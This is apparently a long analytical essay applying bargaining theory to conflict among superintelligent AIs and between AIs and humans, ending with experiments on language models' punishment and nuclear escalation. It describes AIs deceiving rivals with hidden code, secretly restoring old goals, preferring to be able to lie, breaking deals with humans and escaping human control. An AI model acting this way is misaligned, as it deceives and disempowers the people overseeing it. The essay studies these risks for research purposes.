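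### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while B thinks the odds are even. If war would cost each side 0.05 of what they are dividing, A won't accept a share below 0.75 and B won't let A have more than 0.55. No deal can satisfy both when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of the war. Here the estimates add up to 1.3, and the limit is 1.1.

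Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so a disagreement means at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. In 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about their own army than the Russians did. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

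Uncertainty can cause a war even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose B has a 20% chance of winning if it is weak and a 60% chance if it is strong, and A doesn't know which it is. A weak B will accept a share of 0.15, and a strong B will insist on 0.55. If A offers 0.55, it keeps 0.45 for certain. If A offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 when B is weak but fights a war worth 0.35 to it when B is strong. When A thinks B is 70% likely to be weak, the low offer has an expected utility of 0.70, so A makes that offer and accepts a 30% risk of war.

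B can't prevent this just by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. Fearon proves for a similar game that talk alone doesn't reduce the risk of war if A always responds to the same message with the same offer.

Superintelligences might be able to prove claims that states can only assert. If B could prove its strength, a strong B would do so, and A could infer that a silent B was weak, a process economists call unravelling. A would then know what to offer in either case.

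However, proving strength may also reveal a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) discusses a country that could show it is strong by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The other country could then launch a sneak attack that would have been too risky without that knowledge. So the strong country refuses inspection, and the two may end up at war.

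In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that reads the other's. If a program sees that the other will stick to the agreed deal, it reveals the information needed to settle the terms. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that in this setting, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least as much as it could get while being punished. That includes outcomes in which nothing is wasted on war. Clifton suggests a practical version in which two AIs let copies of themselves inspect each other, and the copies report back only what is needed to reach a bargain.

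An AI may not want to be so open. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine one that must defend a castle, which is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose the AI loses 1 point in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker won't believe what it says and will raid the fields, so the AI always loses 1. If everyone knows it can't lie, the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, so the AI loses 5 on average. An AI that doesn't yet know which kind of castle it will have would therefore rather be able to lie.

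Complete openness may also be impossible. Clifton points out that learning how hard a vast AI civilisation would fight might require simulating it in many different situations, which would take a lot of computing power. Both sides might be unable to summarise the answer in a form that the other could check.

### When a deal would not last

Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war if one of them would later break any deal they made. Preventive war is the most important example. Suppose there is a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If the sides fight in the first period, the winner gets both prizes and each side loses 0.05 per period. Side A has a 90% chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 20% in the second period.

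If A fights now, its expected utility is 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 = 1.70. To prevent the war, B can give A the entire first prize, which is worth 1. But in the second period, B could expect 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 from a war, so it would never settle for less. A can therefore expect at most 0.25 of the second prize. The best peaceful offer is worth 1.25, which is less than 1.70, so A attacks.

B would promise A more than this, since B's expected utility from the war is only 0.10. But A knows that B would break the promise.

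| A's chance of winning now | A's chance in the second period | Fighting now | Best peaceful offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.25 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.70 | 1.65 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.45 | Peace is possible |

The last two rows show the same fall of 30 percentage points, but it leads to war only when A starts out very strong. If A is nearly certain to win a war now, it expects to get most of both prizes by fighting. B can offer at most the whole first prize, which isn't enough to make up for what A would lose of the second by waiting.

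Powell's general rule is that peace fails when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than a war would destroy. In the first row, B can secure 0.10 by fighting now and 0.75 by fighting later, an increase of 0.65, while a war would destroy only 0.20. In the last row, the increase is just 0.05.

This can happen even if A doesn't fear an attack by B. As Fearon explains, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Before the First World War, Austria and Germany worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise.

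The advantage of striking first can have a similar effect. If A wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 50% when B does, A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65. B won't let A have more than 0.55, because B could attack first. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a side that bargains gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

Sometimes a deal changes who would win a later fight. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. AIs bargaining over chips would face the same problem, because whoever gets the chips can use them to become stronger. Powell describes Fearon's result that if small concessions always cause small changes in power, the two sides can keep adjusting the division without ever fighting. But a sudden jump in power can still cause a war, so the AIs might be able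 to trade chips a few at a time unless one more batch would lead to a breakthrough.

A rising side could also give away some of its new strength. In the first row of the table, peace would be possible only if B left A with at least a 65% chance of winning in the second period. An AI might do this by transferring chips or slowing its own development. Clifton notes that two AIs could instead build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither could break it.

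### Agents that can read each other's code

Agents that can inspect each other's code may also be able to escape the prisoner's dilemma. In a program game, each side submits a program that plays on its behalf and can read the other program's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, in which each side submits a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

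In Salib and Goldstein's version of the dilemma, two sides that both submit this program leave each other alone and get 3000 each. If A switches to a program that always attacks, the two programs no longer match, so B's program attacks too and A gets only 1000. Neither side can gain by changing its program. This is called a program equilibrium, and it holds even though the sides play only once.

Tennenholtz's program is very brittle. A trivial difference, such as a renamed variable, makes it attack a program that would have cooperated. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, describes a sturdier program called FairBot, which their institute developed. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming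 languages, although the rule looks circular because each needs a proof about the other.

These results assume that the code each side shows is the code it will run. A deceptive AI could show its rival an honest program and keep a different one on a hidden computer. Miller and colleagues consider a subtler trick in which an AI actually changes its goal to win a rival's trust, but first hides a virus that will later restore the old goal. The changed AI would not want its old goal restored, so it would search its own code for such a virus. That search would use resources, and its partners would still worry that it had missed something.

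Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third that both trust, and hand over power to it in small steps. The small steps limit how much either can gain by cheating. If each transfers 1% of its power at a time, one that stops after its partner's latest transfer has an advantage of only about 1%, which may not be worth a war.

All this takes time that AIs in a race may not have. Clifton points out that an AI might have to choose between building a more transparent successor and keeping up with its competitors. Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another, so these methods could be unavailable when they are most needed. Partial progress isn't necessarily safer, since an AI whose commitments are slightly more believable may also make more threats.

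### Changing goals to win trust

An agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it might make keeping its promises a final goal. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to change its goals like this only if doing so serves its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it wants. An AI that already dominates everyone has no need to impress them, but one that faces a few powerful rivals might change its goals somewhat. If many equally advanced AIs were struggling to survive, competition might push each to give up nearly everything it originally wanted to become a more attractive ally.

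Miller and colleagues present this as a violation of the orthogonality thesis. It conflicts with the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, but they accept that almost any combination could exist in some environment.

Changing goals as part of a bargain can go badly wrong. In one example, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both objects equally. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip AI has now helped rid the universe of paperclips, although each change seemed worthwhile at the time. It could have avoided this by committing in advance to refuse any later change that would be a loss under its original goal.

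### A state that promises restraint

Governments can't rewrite their goals or publish their source code. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If those countries expected the United States to gain overwhelming power and use it against them, they might start a preventive war.

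Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first is the shift in power that Powell described. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. The second is that the country's intentions may change, because leaders are replaced and power can change the people who hold it. A superintelligence that keeps improving itself might pose both problems for its rivals, since a later version could be much stronger and have different goals.

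Spending money to show good faith wouldn't help much. An aggressive country would gain even more than a peaceful one by avoiding a preventive war, since it could later dominate everyone. It would therefore be willing to pay at least as much to appear peaceful. A deposit that a country loses only if it attacks is more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But the deposit might have to be enormous, and a country with overwhelming power might be able to take it back by force.

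Rivals could also try to make an attack impossible, for instance by building AIs that refuse to help with one. They would have to verify that every known AI had this restriction and that no secret AIs existed. The restriction would also have to carry over to every AI that these AIs helped build. Patell and Guest warn that constraining an AI's behaviour so firmly could make mistakes hard to correct or lock in a bad principle.

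The promise doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then attack. The total risk of attack is 10%. If the rival would start a preventive war only when the risk was above 8%, lowering the last estimate to 30% would prevent the war by reducing the total risk to 7.5%.

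### Commitments that clash

Credible commitments can also cause a war. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one changes its goals so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, the other will probably give in. But if both do this, neither gets anything.

The same thing can happen inside a bargaining range. In the earlier example, where A had a 60% chance of winning, suppose each side can stay flexible or commit to holding out for a better share. A would hold out for 0.64 and B would refuse to let A have more than 0.56, so if both hold out, they fight.

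| | B holds out | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.64, 0.36 |
| **A stays flexible** | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.40 |

A gains 0.04 by holding out if B is flexible and loses only 0.01 if B holds out too. A should therefore hold out unless it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same, and B should reason the same way about A. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold out, both commit to holding out and they go to war, even though neither lied or broke a promise.

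If one side commits first and makes sure the other knows it, the other side's best option is to give way. This can start a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit first, perhaps before learning much about its opponent. Reading the opponent's code may come too late to help, because the code might already contain an incompatible commitment. Clifton concludes that better disclosure and more credible commitments can't solve this problem by themselves, because agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to.

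An AI could make its commitment to a demand less dangerous by adding a fallback clause. If the other side's demand is incompatible, both would try a second bargaining procedure, then a third if that fails. This helps only if both AIs include such a clause and their procedures are compatible.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another safeguard, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is an agreement that changes how a conflict plays out so that, whatever would have happened without it, nobody ends up worse off. For instance, A and B could agree to replace any war with a simulated one, after which the loser hands over the prize. When both hold out, A expects 0.60 instead of 0.55, and B expects 0.40 instead of 0.35.

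Less damaging wars could make both sides more stubborn. If B would have been flexible before but now holds out, A's share falls from 0.64 to 0.60. To avoid this, the two could bargain through delegates that treat a simulated war as if it were as bad as a real one, and so make the same demands as before. Each side would have to verify that the other's delegate worked this way. According to Clifton, the version proposed by Oesterheld and Conitzer relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose, so it may not be available to AIs early in a race.

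### Deals that leave humans out

A values handshake divides the future among the agents that could fight for it. In Alexander's example, the paperclip AI gets 60%, the thumbtack AI gets 40%, and the humans who built one of them get nothing.

Humans might hope to bargain for a share before an AI becomes too powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a company whose AI is still weak enough to shut down. A reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Both the company and its AI would benefit if the company let the AI grow stronger in return for a good future for humans.

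Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the AI would keep its side of a deal with humans. It probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake, and nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence. Even if it could bind itself, humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a false one.

They compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so it is a good buy only if it is more than 80% likely to work. Sellers who can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars will offer broken ones. In the same way, an AI might keep its deals with agents that can read its mind and break its deals with humans. It could offer humans tools for reading its mind, but they wouldn't know whether to trust the tools.

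The young AI may not know what it will want later, either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. They also mention European settlers who broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist them. But they acknowledge that some rulers have rewarded even foreign supporters generously, and that weaker AIs might keep their promises.

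The bargaining model gives a rough idea of how much humans could demand. Suppose a superintelligence has a 99.9% chance of beating them, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.0001 of the prize, whoever wins. It would give up at most 0.0011 of the prize to avoid a war. If the prize is the solar system, that could still be far more than people need. The more serious problem is the one behind preventive wars, with humans as the declining side. The AI may become strong enough to take back whatever it gave them.

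Humans might have more influence if two AIs were competing for their support. If each AI had 45% of the total strength and humans had 10%, either AI could gain a majority by allying with them. But the two AIs could instead merge and have 90%, and they would be better able to check each other's promises. Humans would do better if one of the AIs cared about them, because a merger would then preserve that concern in proportion to that AI's strength, even if no human took part in the negotiations.

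In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein is also worried, but thinks institutions could make peace more likely. Goldstein considers AIs with roughly human-level power and uses Fearon's model to explain why they and humans might fight. The two sides could easily disagree about who would win, since AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war. Humans may also refuse to believe that AIs can bargain at all. And because AIs are likely to improve quickly, humans may be tempted to start a preventive war. A compromise over whether an AI can improve itself, or whether humans keep an off switch, would also shift power from one side to the other.

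Goldstein adds that such a war might be hard to limit. Suppose both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should then limit itself only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can often find an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline, or agree to spare each other's civilians. AIs may have no territory or civilians of their own, so it is less clear what they and humans could agree to spare.

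Goldstein proposes reducing the danger by measuring AI abilities better, limiting how quickly they grow, and giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Property and contract rights would let AIs trade with people, so both sides would have more to lose from a war. AIs could also become citizens of democratic states or have a democratic state of their own, since democracies rarely fight each other. It is much less certain that this pattern would hold for AIs, because it comes entirely from human societies.

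Goldstein disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less than it first appears, because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Goldstein says the bargaining model doesn't apply to AIs dramatically stronger than humans, any more than it applies to people who step on ant-hills. Courts and trade can restrain an AI that needs human customers and could lose a war, but they would do little to restrain one that could replace those customers and ignore the courts.

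The limit on growth is therefore the most important of Goldstein's proposals. It would reduce the temptation to start a preventive war, and it would keep AIs from outgrowing the institutions meant to restrain them. But humans would have to enforce it on every developer, including any that expected to gain a decisive lead by breaking it.

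## Spite, revenge and the threat of punishment

In the bargains described so far, each side harms the other only to gain something or avoid a loss. A superintelligence might also act in ways that look vindictive, and only some of these acts would serve its goals. Suppose the pi agent and the paperclip agent have divided a cluster of 100 stars between them.

Punishment is meant to change what others do later. If the paperclip agent raids a factory, the pi agent might wreck two factories in response, at some loss to itself, to prevent more raids.

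Revenge is harm done after deterrence has failed, when the harm can no longer change the outcome. Suppose the paperclip agent has launched an attack that the pi agent can't survive, and the pi agent uses its last weapons to destroy the attacker, although this won't save any digits of pi.

An agent can also refuse to settle for less than it demanded. The pi agent demands 60 stars and fights on when the paperclip agent offers 55, even though it expects the war to leave it with 45. In the extreme case, which Clifton calls "unforgivingness", an agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept any terms but its own.

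Spite is a willingness to accept a loss to harm another, with no expected gain. For example, the pi agent burns up one of its own stars to ruin three of the paperclip agent's, although the paperclip agent has never threatened it.

An agent that cares only about digits has an ordinary reason to punish whenever it would lose more digits to the raids this prevents than to the punishment itself. It has no such reason to take revenge, turn down the 55 stars or burn its own star, because none of these gets it more digits. But it might have a reason to become an agent that would take revenge or refuse to settle, if its rival knew this in advance and behaved better as a result. Becoming spiteful is harder to justify, because although a reputation for spite might frighten others into giving way, neighbours who expect to be harmed whatever they do have little reason to behave well.

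These motives can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) compares two experiments in which an animal could cut off its partner's food. Chimpanzees did so mostly after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more food, no matter how the partner got it, which looks like spite.

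### The paradox of retaliation

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a rival superpower. The nation is confident that the threat will work provided it really intends to carry it out, so it has very good reasons to form that intention. In a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka added that such a nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if an attack came, because retaliating would harm innocent people.

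An agent with no morals faces a similar problem. Suppose peace is worth 100 to the pi agent. An attack would leave it with 10 and gain the paperclip agent 30. Retaliation would then take another 2 from the pi agent and 80 from the paperclip agent. After an attack, the pi agent would have 10 if it did nothing and 8 if it retaliated, so it would do nothing. The paperclip agent can predict this, so it attacks. If the pi agent were certain to retaliate, attacking would leave the paperclip agent 50 worse off, so it would not attack and the pi agent would keep its 100.

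A rational agent may not be able to simply decide to retaliate. Kroon explains in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that retaliation serves no useful purpose because it comes only after deterrence has failed, and a rational agent knows this. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to carry it out. *Devil's Bargains*, a reply to Gauthier, rejects this inference. By 1994 Gauthier had given up the claim for threats, though not for promises to cooperate.

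A superintelligence might not need to settle this dispute, because it could commit itself to retaliating. It could give control of its weapons to a simple machine that responds to any attack by firing, or rewrite itself to want revenge. This works only if the paperclip agent can check that it has happened and the pi agent can't undo it. If the pi agent could switch the machine off, it would do so as soon as deterrence had failed, to keep 10 rather than 8. Making revenge a final goal solves that problem, because the agent would not want to give the goal up, but it could then still want revenge after the danger that made this useful had passed.

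A machine that retaliates automatically can also make mistakes. Suppose it lowers the risk of attack from 10% to 1%, but has a 10% chance of firing at a peaceful rival and starting a war that leaves the pi agent with a utility of 8. The pi agent's expected utility is then about 90 with the machine and 91 without it. The machine is worth having only if false alarms are rarer than this.

### When both sides have bound themselves

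Binding oneself is most dangerous when the other side has done the same. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, since this is the only way to stay free. Then the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die.

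Whether two such commitments clash depends on what triggers them. Two agents that retaliate only when attacked can coexist peacefully indefinitely, because neither will attack first. But if two agents have each committed to attack unless they get 60 of the 100 stars, they will fight, as with the incompatible commitments described earlier. An agent that has committed to ignoring threats is safe from blackmail only if the blackmailer learns of the commitment in time.

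Even purely defensive commitments can fail after an accident. Suppose one of the pi agent's weapons goes off by mistake. The paperclip agent's machine retaliates, the pi agent's machine registers this as an attack, and both sides fire all their weapons. They could agree to tolerate a limited reply to an accident, but each would then have to worry that the other might stage an accident as an excuse to strike without punishment.

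### How selection can favour spite

An agent could also become spiteful without deciding to. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*, the biologist W. D. Hamilton (1970) asked whether an animal would ever harm itself to harm another more. According to *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001), Hamilton at first thought natural selection couldn't favour this, but changed his mind after discussions with George Price.

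Under Hamilton's earlier rule for altruism, selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the relative gains, and r is how closely related they are. When an animal harms another, b is negative, so rb can be positive only if r is negative too. A negative r means that the victim is less genetically similar to the attacker than the average member of the population is. In a small population, this is true of any unrelated victim if the average includes the attacker, which is perfectly similar to itself. With four members, r is −1/3. If an act then reduces the victim's fitness by 3, rb is 1, so selection neither favours nor opposes the act if it reduces the attacker's fitness by 1.

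Comparing scores gives the same answer without any genetics. Suppose an agent pays 1 to cost one opponent 3.

| Number of players | Change in its own score | Change in the others' average score | Change relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

The agent always loses by its own score, but relative to the average of the others it gains when there are two or three players, breaks even at four and loses beyond that. Schaffer (1988) found the same pattern more generally in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. In a finite population, stable strategies raise a player's own payoff and lower its competitors' payoffs, and they do more to lower competitors' payoffs when the population is smaller.

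*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) objects that this is really selfishness, because an animal that harms its competitors leaves more room for its own offspring and so benefits overall. The paper shows that true spite can evolve only if the animal singles out victims who are less related to it than the others who benefit from their loss. This explains why the behaviour spreads, but not what the animal wants. An animal could harm others as an end in itself because its ancestors gained by doing so.

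Spite can also spread in a large population if survival depends on one-on-one contests. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) illustrates this with a game between hawks and doves. Two doves share a prize worth 1. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two hawks fight and average −0.5 each. If animals reproduce according to their average payoff, the population settles at half hawks and half doves. But if the winner of each contest replaces the loser, hawks replace every dove they meet and eventually take over. Each animal then averages −0.5, compared with 0.5 in a population of doves.

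This can happen even when one-on-one contests only partly determine success. In a simulation with 1,000 animals and slightly different payoffs, Morgan and Steiglitz found that the population settled at 667 hawks when only average payoffs mattered. Giving the one-on-one result a weight of 10% raised the number of hawks to 815, and a weight of 20% eliminated the doves.

### Training that rewards beating opponents

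Developers could create the same pressure when they train AIs against each other. If they pair AIs up and keep whichever scores higher, an AI that gives up 1 point to take 3 from its opponent gains 2 points relative to that opponent. The same move would only lower the AI's chances if developers kept the AIs with the highest scores regardless of how their opponents did.

Having many players isn't always a safeguard against spite, because the table compares an agent with the average of the others, and sometimes only the top score matters. Suppose ten AIs compete and only the top scorer survives. The leader has 10 points, a second AI has 9, and the rest have at most 7. If the second AI gives up 1 point to take 3 away from the leader, it wins by 8 to 7. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises a related problem about how to reward people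 who enter programs in tournaments of games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways training could produce spite. It defines spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, which includes valuing revenge for its own sake.

An AI could become spiteful through the competitive selection just described. Spite could also work as a commitment, because opponents give way to an AI that they believe will accept large losses in a fight. This works only if they can tell what the AI wants. An AI could also learn spite by imitating people, who often retaliate even when it does them no good. For example, people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

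Finally, an AI could learn behaviour that is useful in training but generalises badly. Suppose AIs in training learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If none of them ever betrays another, they never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. The AI might then punish a real rival far more than deterrence requires.

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting AIs by their own scores, giving them some reward for benefiting others, replacing zero-sum games in training, and filtering out human examples of pointless retaliation. These measures might help even if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended, because developers can avoid rewarding an AI for thwarting others without knowing what goals it will end up with.

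It is much less certain that the effect would last. Macé and colleagues point out that an AI's early motives might not carry over into its final goals, or might do so in ways nobody can predict. Developers also want AIs to be able to punish bad behaviour, so they need a way to distinguish an AI that punishes to deter from one that wants to cause harm. And rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they believe is less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this last effect to be small, partly because rivals may know little about how developers trained the AI. But if rivals can't tell how spiteful an AI is, spite is also less useful as a commitment.

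### Costly punishment in language models

Several experiments measure whether language models will accept a loss to harm others, although none isolates spite. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every copy received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Copies that joined a group with sanctions could then spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or make that member lose 3.

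In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, with punishments per reward ranging from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Since a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total and a reward destroys none, this is some evidence against the models having a general taste for harm.

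Models were much more punitive in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which compared 4,068 AI agents, built from four models, with 1,159 people. Each participant had 10 points and saw how someone had divided 30 points with another person. The participant could then reduce the divider's earnings to nothing at a cost of 0 to 9 points. All four models did this more often than people and were generally less sensitive to the cost. Punishment jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and stayed high for more unequal splits.

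Participants judged many splits, but each was an anonymous, one-off encounter, so punishing a divider could not have helped them later. The sharp jump, however, suggests that the models were enforcing a fairness rule rather than harming people for its own sake. Liu and colleagues also found that asking participants to rate their feelings made both people and models punish more.

DeepSeek-V3 punished only about once for every 20 times it rewarded in the public goods game, but it punished more often than people did in the game about unfair splits. This may be because the second game offered no way to reward anybody. A model's willingness to punish in one game may therefore be a poor predictor of what it would do when it has other options.

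The behaviour closest to spite appears in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game where players could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. In three of the sizes, players who contributed more to the group were punished more. In two of these, this happened in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so it can't have been revenge. Being punished in one round also had almost no relation to punishing others in the next.

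Still, paying to harm the most generous player doesn't prove spite, because a small model that misunderstood what the points did could do the same. The largest model mostly punished low contributors instead, and Teo warns that the results changed with the wording and need replication. All the models in these three experiments were available by early 2025, and the newest models are far more capable.

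A better test could adapt one from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025). In the original, a model and its partner each start with 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which is doubled. The model gives its 50 and is told that its partner gave nothing. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. An experimenter could test for spite by offering the same choice after the partner had also given its 50. If the model still removed points, neither deterrence nor revenge would explain it. The experimenter would also need to give the model a large lead at the start, to rule out removing points just to finish first.

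### What a little spite would do

Clifton considers pure spite and unforgivingness quite unlikely on the face of it. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its only aim were to make another's outcome as bad as possible. Clifton's view is plausible, because even training that rewards beating opponents also rewards an AI for its own score, and the experiments with language models don't show an indiscriminate wish to harm. But Clifton warns that milder forms would make other causes of conflict worse by shrinking the range of deals that an agent prefers to fighting.

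The bargaining model shows how large this effect can be. Return to the two sides dividing a prize worth 1, where a war would cost each of them 0.05. Suppose each now values a loss to its rival at k times as much as an equal gain for itself. War hurts each side less, because the rival's loss partly makes up for its own, so its net loss is 0.05(1 − k). Conceding part of the prize hurts more, because the rival gains what it gives up. Each side will therefore concede at most

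0.05 × (1 − k) / (1 + k)

below what it expects to win in a war.

If k is 0, the bargaining range is 0.10 wide, as before. If k is 0.5, it is only about 0.03 wide. The two sides can still make a deal if they agree about who would win, but a small disagreement can lead to war. Suppose A thinks it has a 63% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 42% chance. Without spite they could settle, because their estimates add up to 1.05 and the limit is 1.10. With a k of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.03 and they go to war.

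If k is 1, the range disappears, because each side cares only about how much better or worse it does than the other. Selecting AIs by which one wins each pairing rewards this attitude. An AI trained that way might learn to apply it only inside a game, but if it carried the attitude into a real dispute, it would have no reason to prefer a deal to a war, even if it weren't purely spiteful.

Spite could also make an agent attack a rival that it would otherwise leave alone. In the earlier example, the paperclip agent was confined to a single star, and the pi agent would lose an expected 100,000 stars by attacking to take it. If the pi agent also valued the paperclip agent's ruin as much as 100,000 stars, a millionth of what it owned, it would attack even though the paperclip agent posed no danger.

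## How present AI systems treat rivals in experiments

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but researchers can put present AI systems into conflicts and watch what they do. The systems in these experiments are language models, which are trained first to continue human writing and then to be useful and well behaved. Their behaviour is evidence about how systems built from human text reason when they have a rival. It is much weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would choose, because that agent might see options the models miss or have different goals.

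Present models can still provide counterexamples. One model that can reason about strategy but spares a rival it could safely destroy is enough to refute the claim that all such systems will destroy a rival whenever they safely can. One model that destroys a harmless rival likewise refutes the claim that learning from human writing is enough to make a system merciful.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional nations in wargames. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases these races led to the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

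### A simulated nuclear crisis

A much longer experiment followed in February 2026. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two-player games, with each player leading a nuclear-armed state. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

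One state has better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other has a much larger army. Each turn, both leaders choose at the same time from 30 options, which range from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. A model first assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's move. It then announces an intention and separately chooses an action, which needn't match the announcement.

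Each model can see what its opponent announced and did over the last five turns. Older turns drop out of view, except for major betrayals, which fade more slowly. When a model chooses nuclear signalling or anything more extreme, there is also a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation will accidentally escalate its choice by one to three steps. Only that model learns that the escalation was an accident.

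Payne reports that models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to offer a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

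Who won depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

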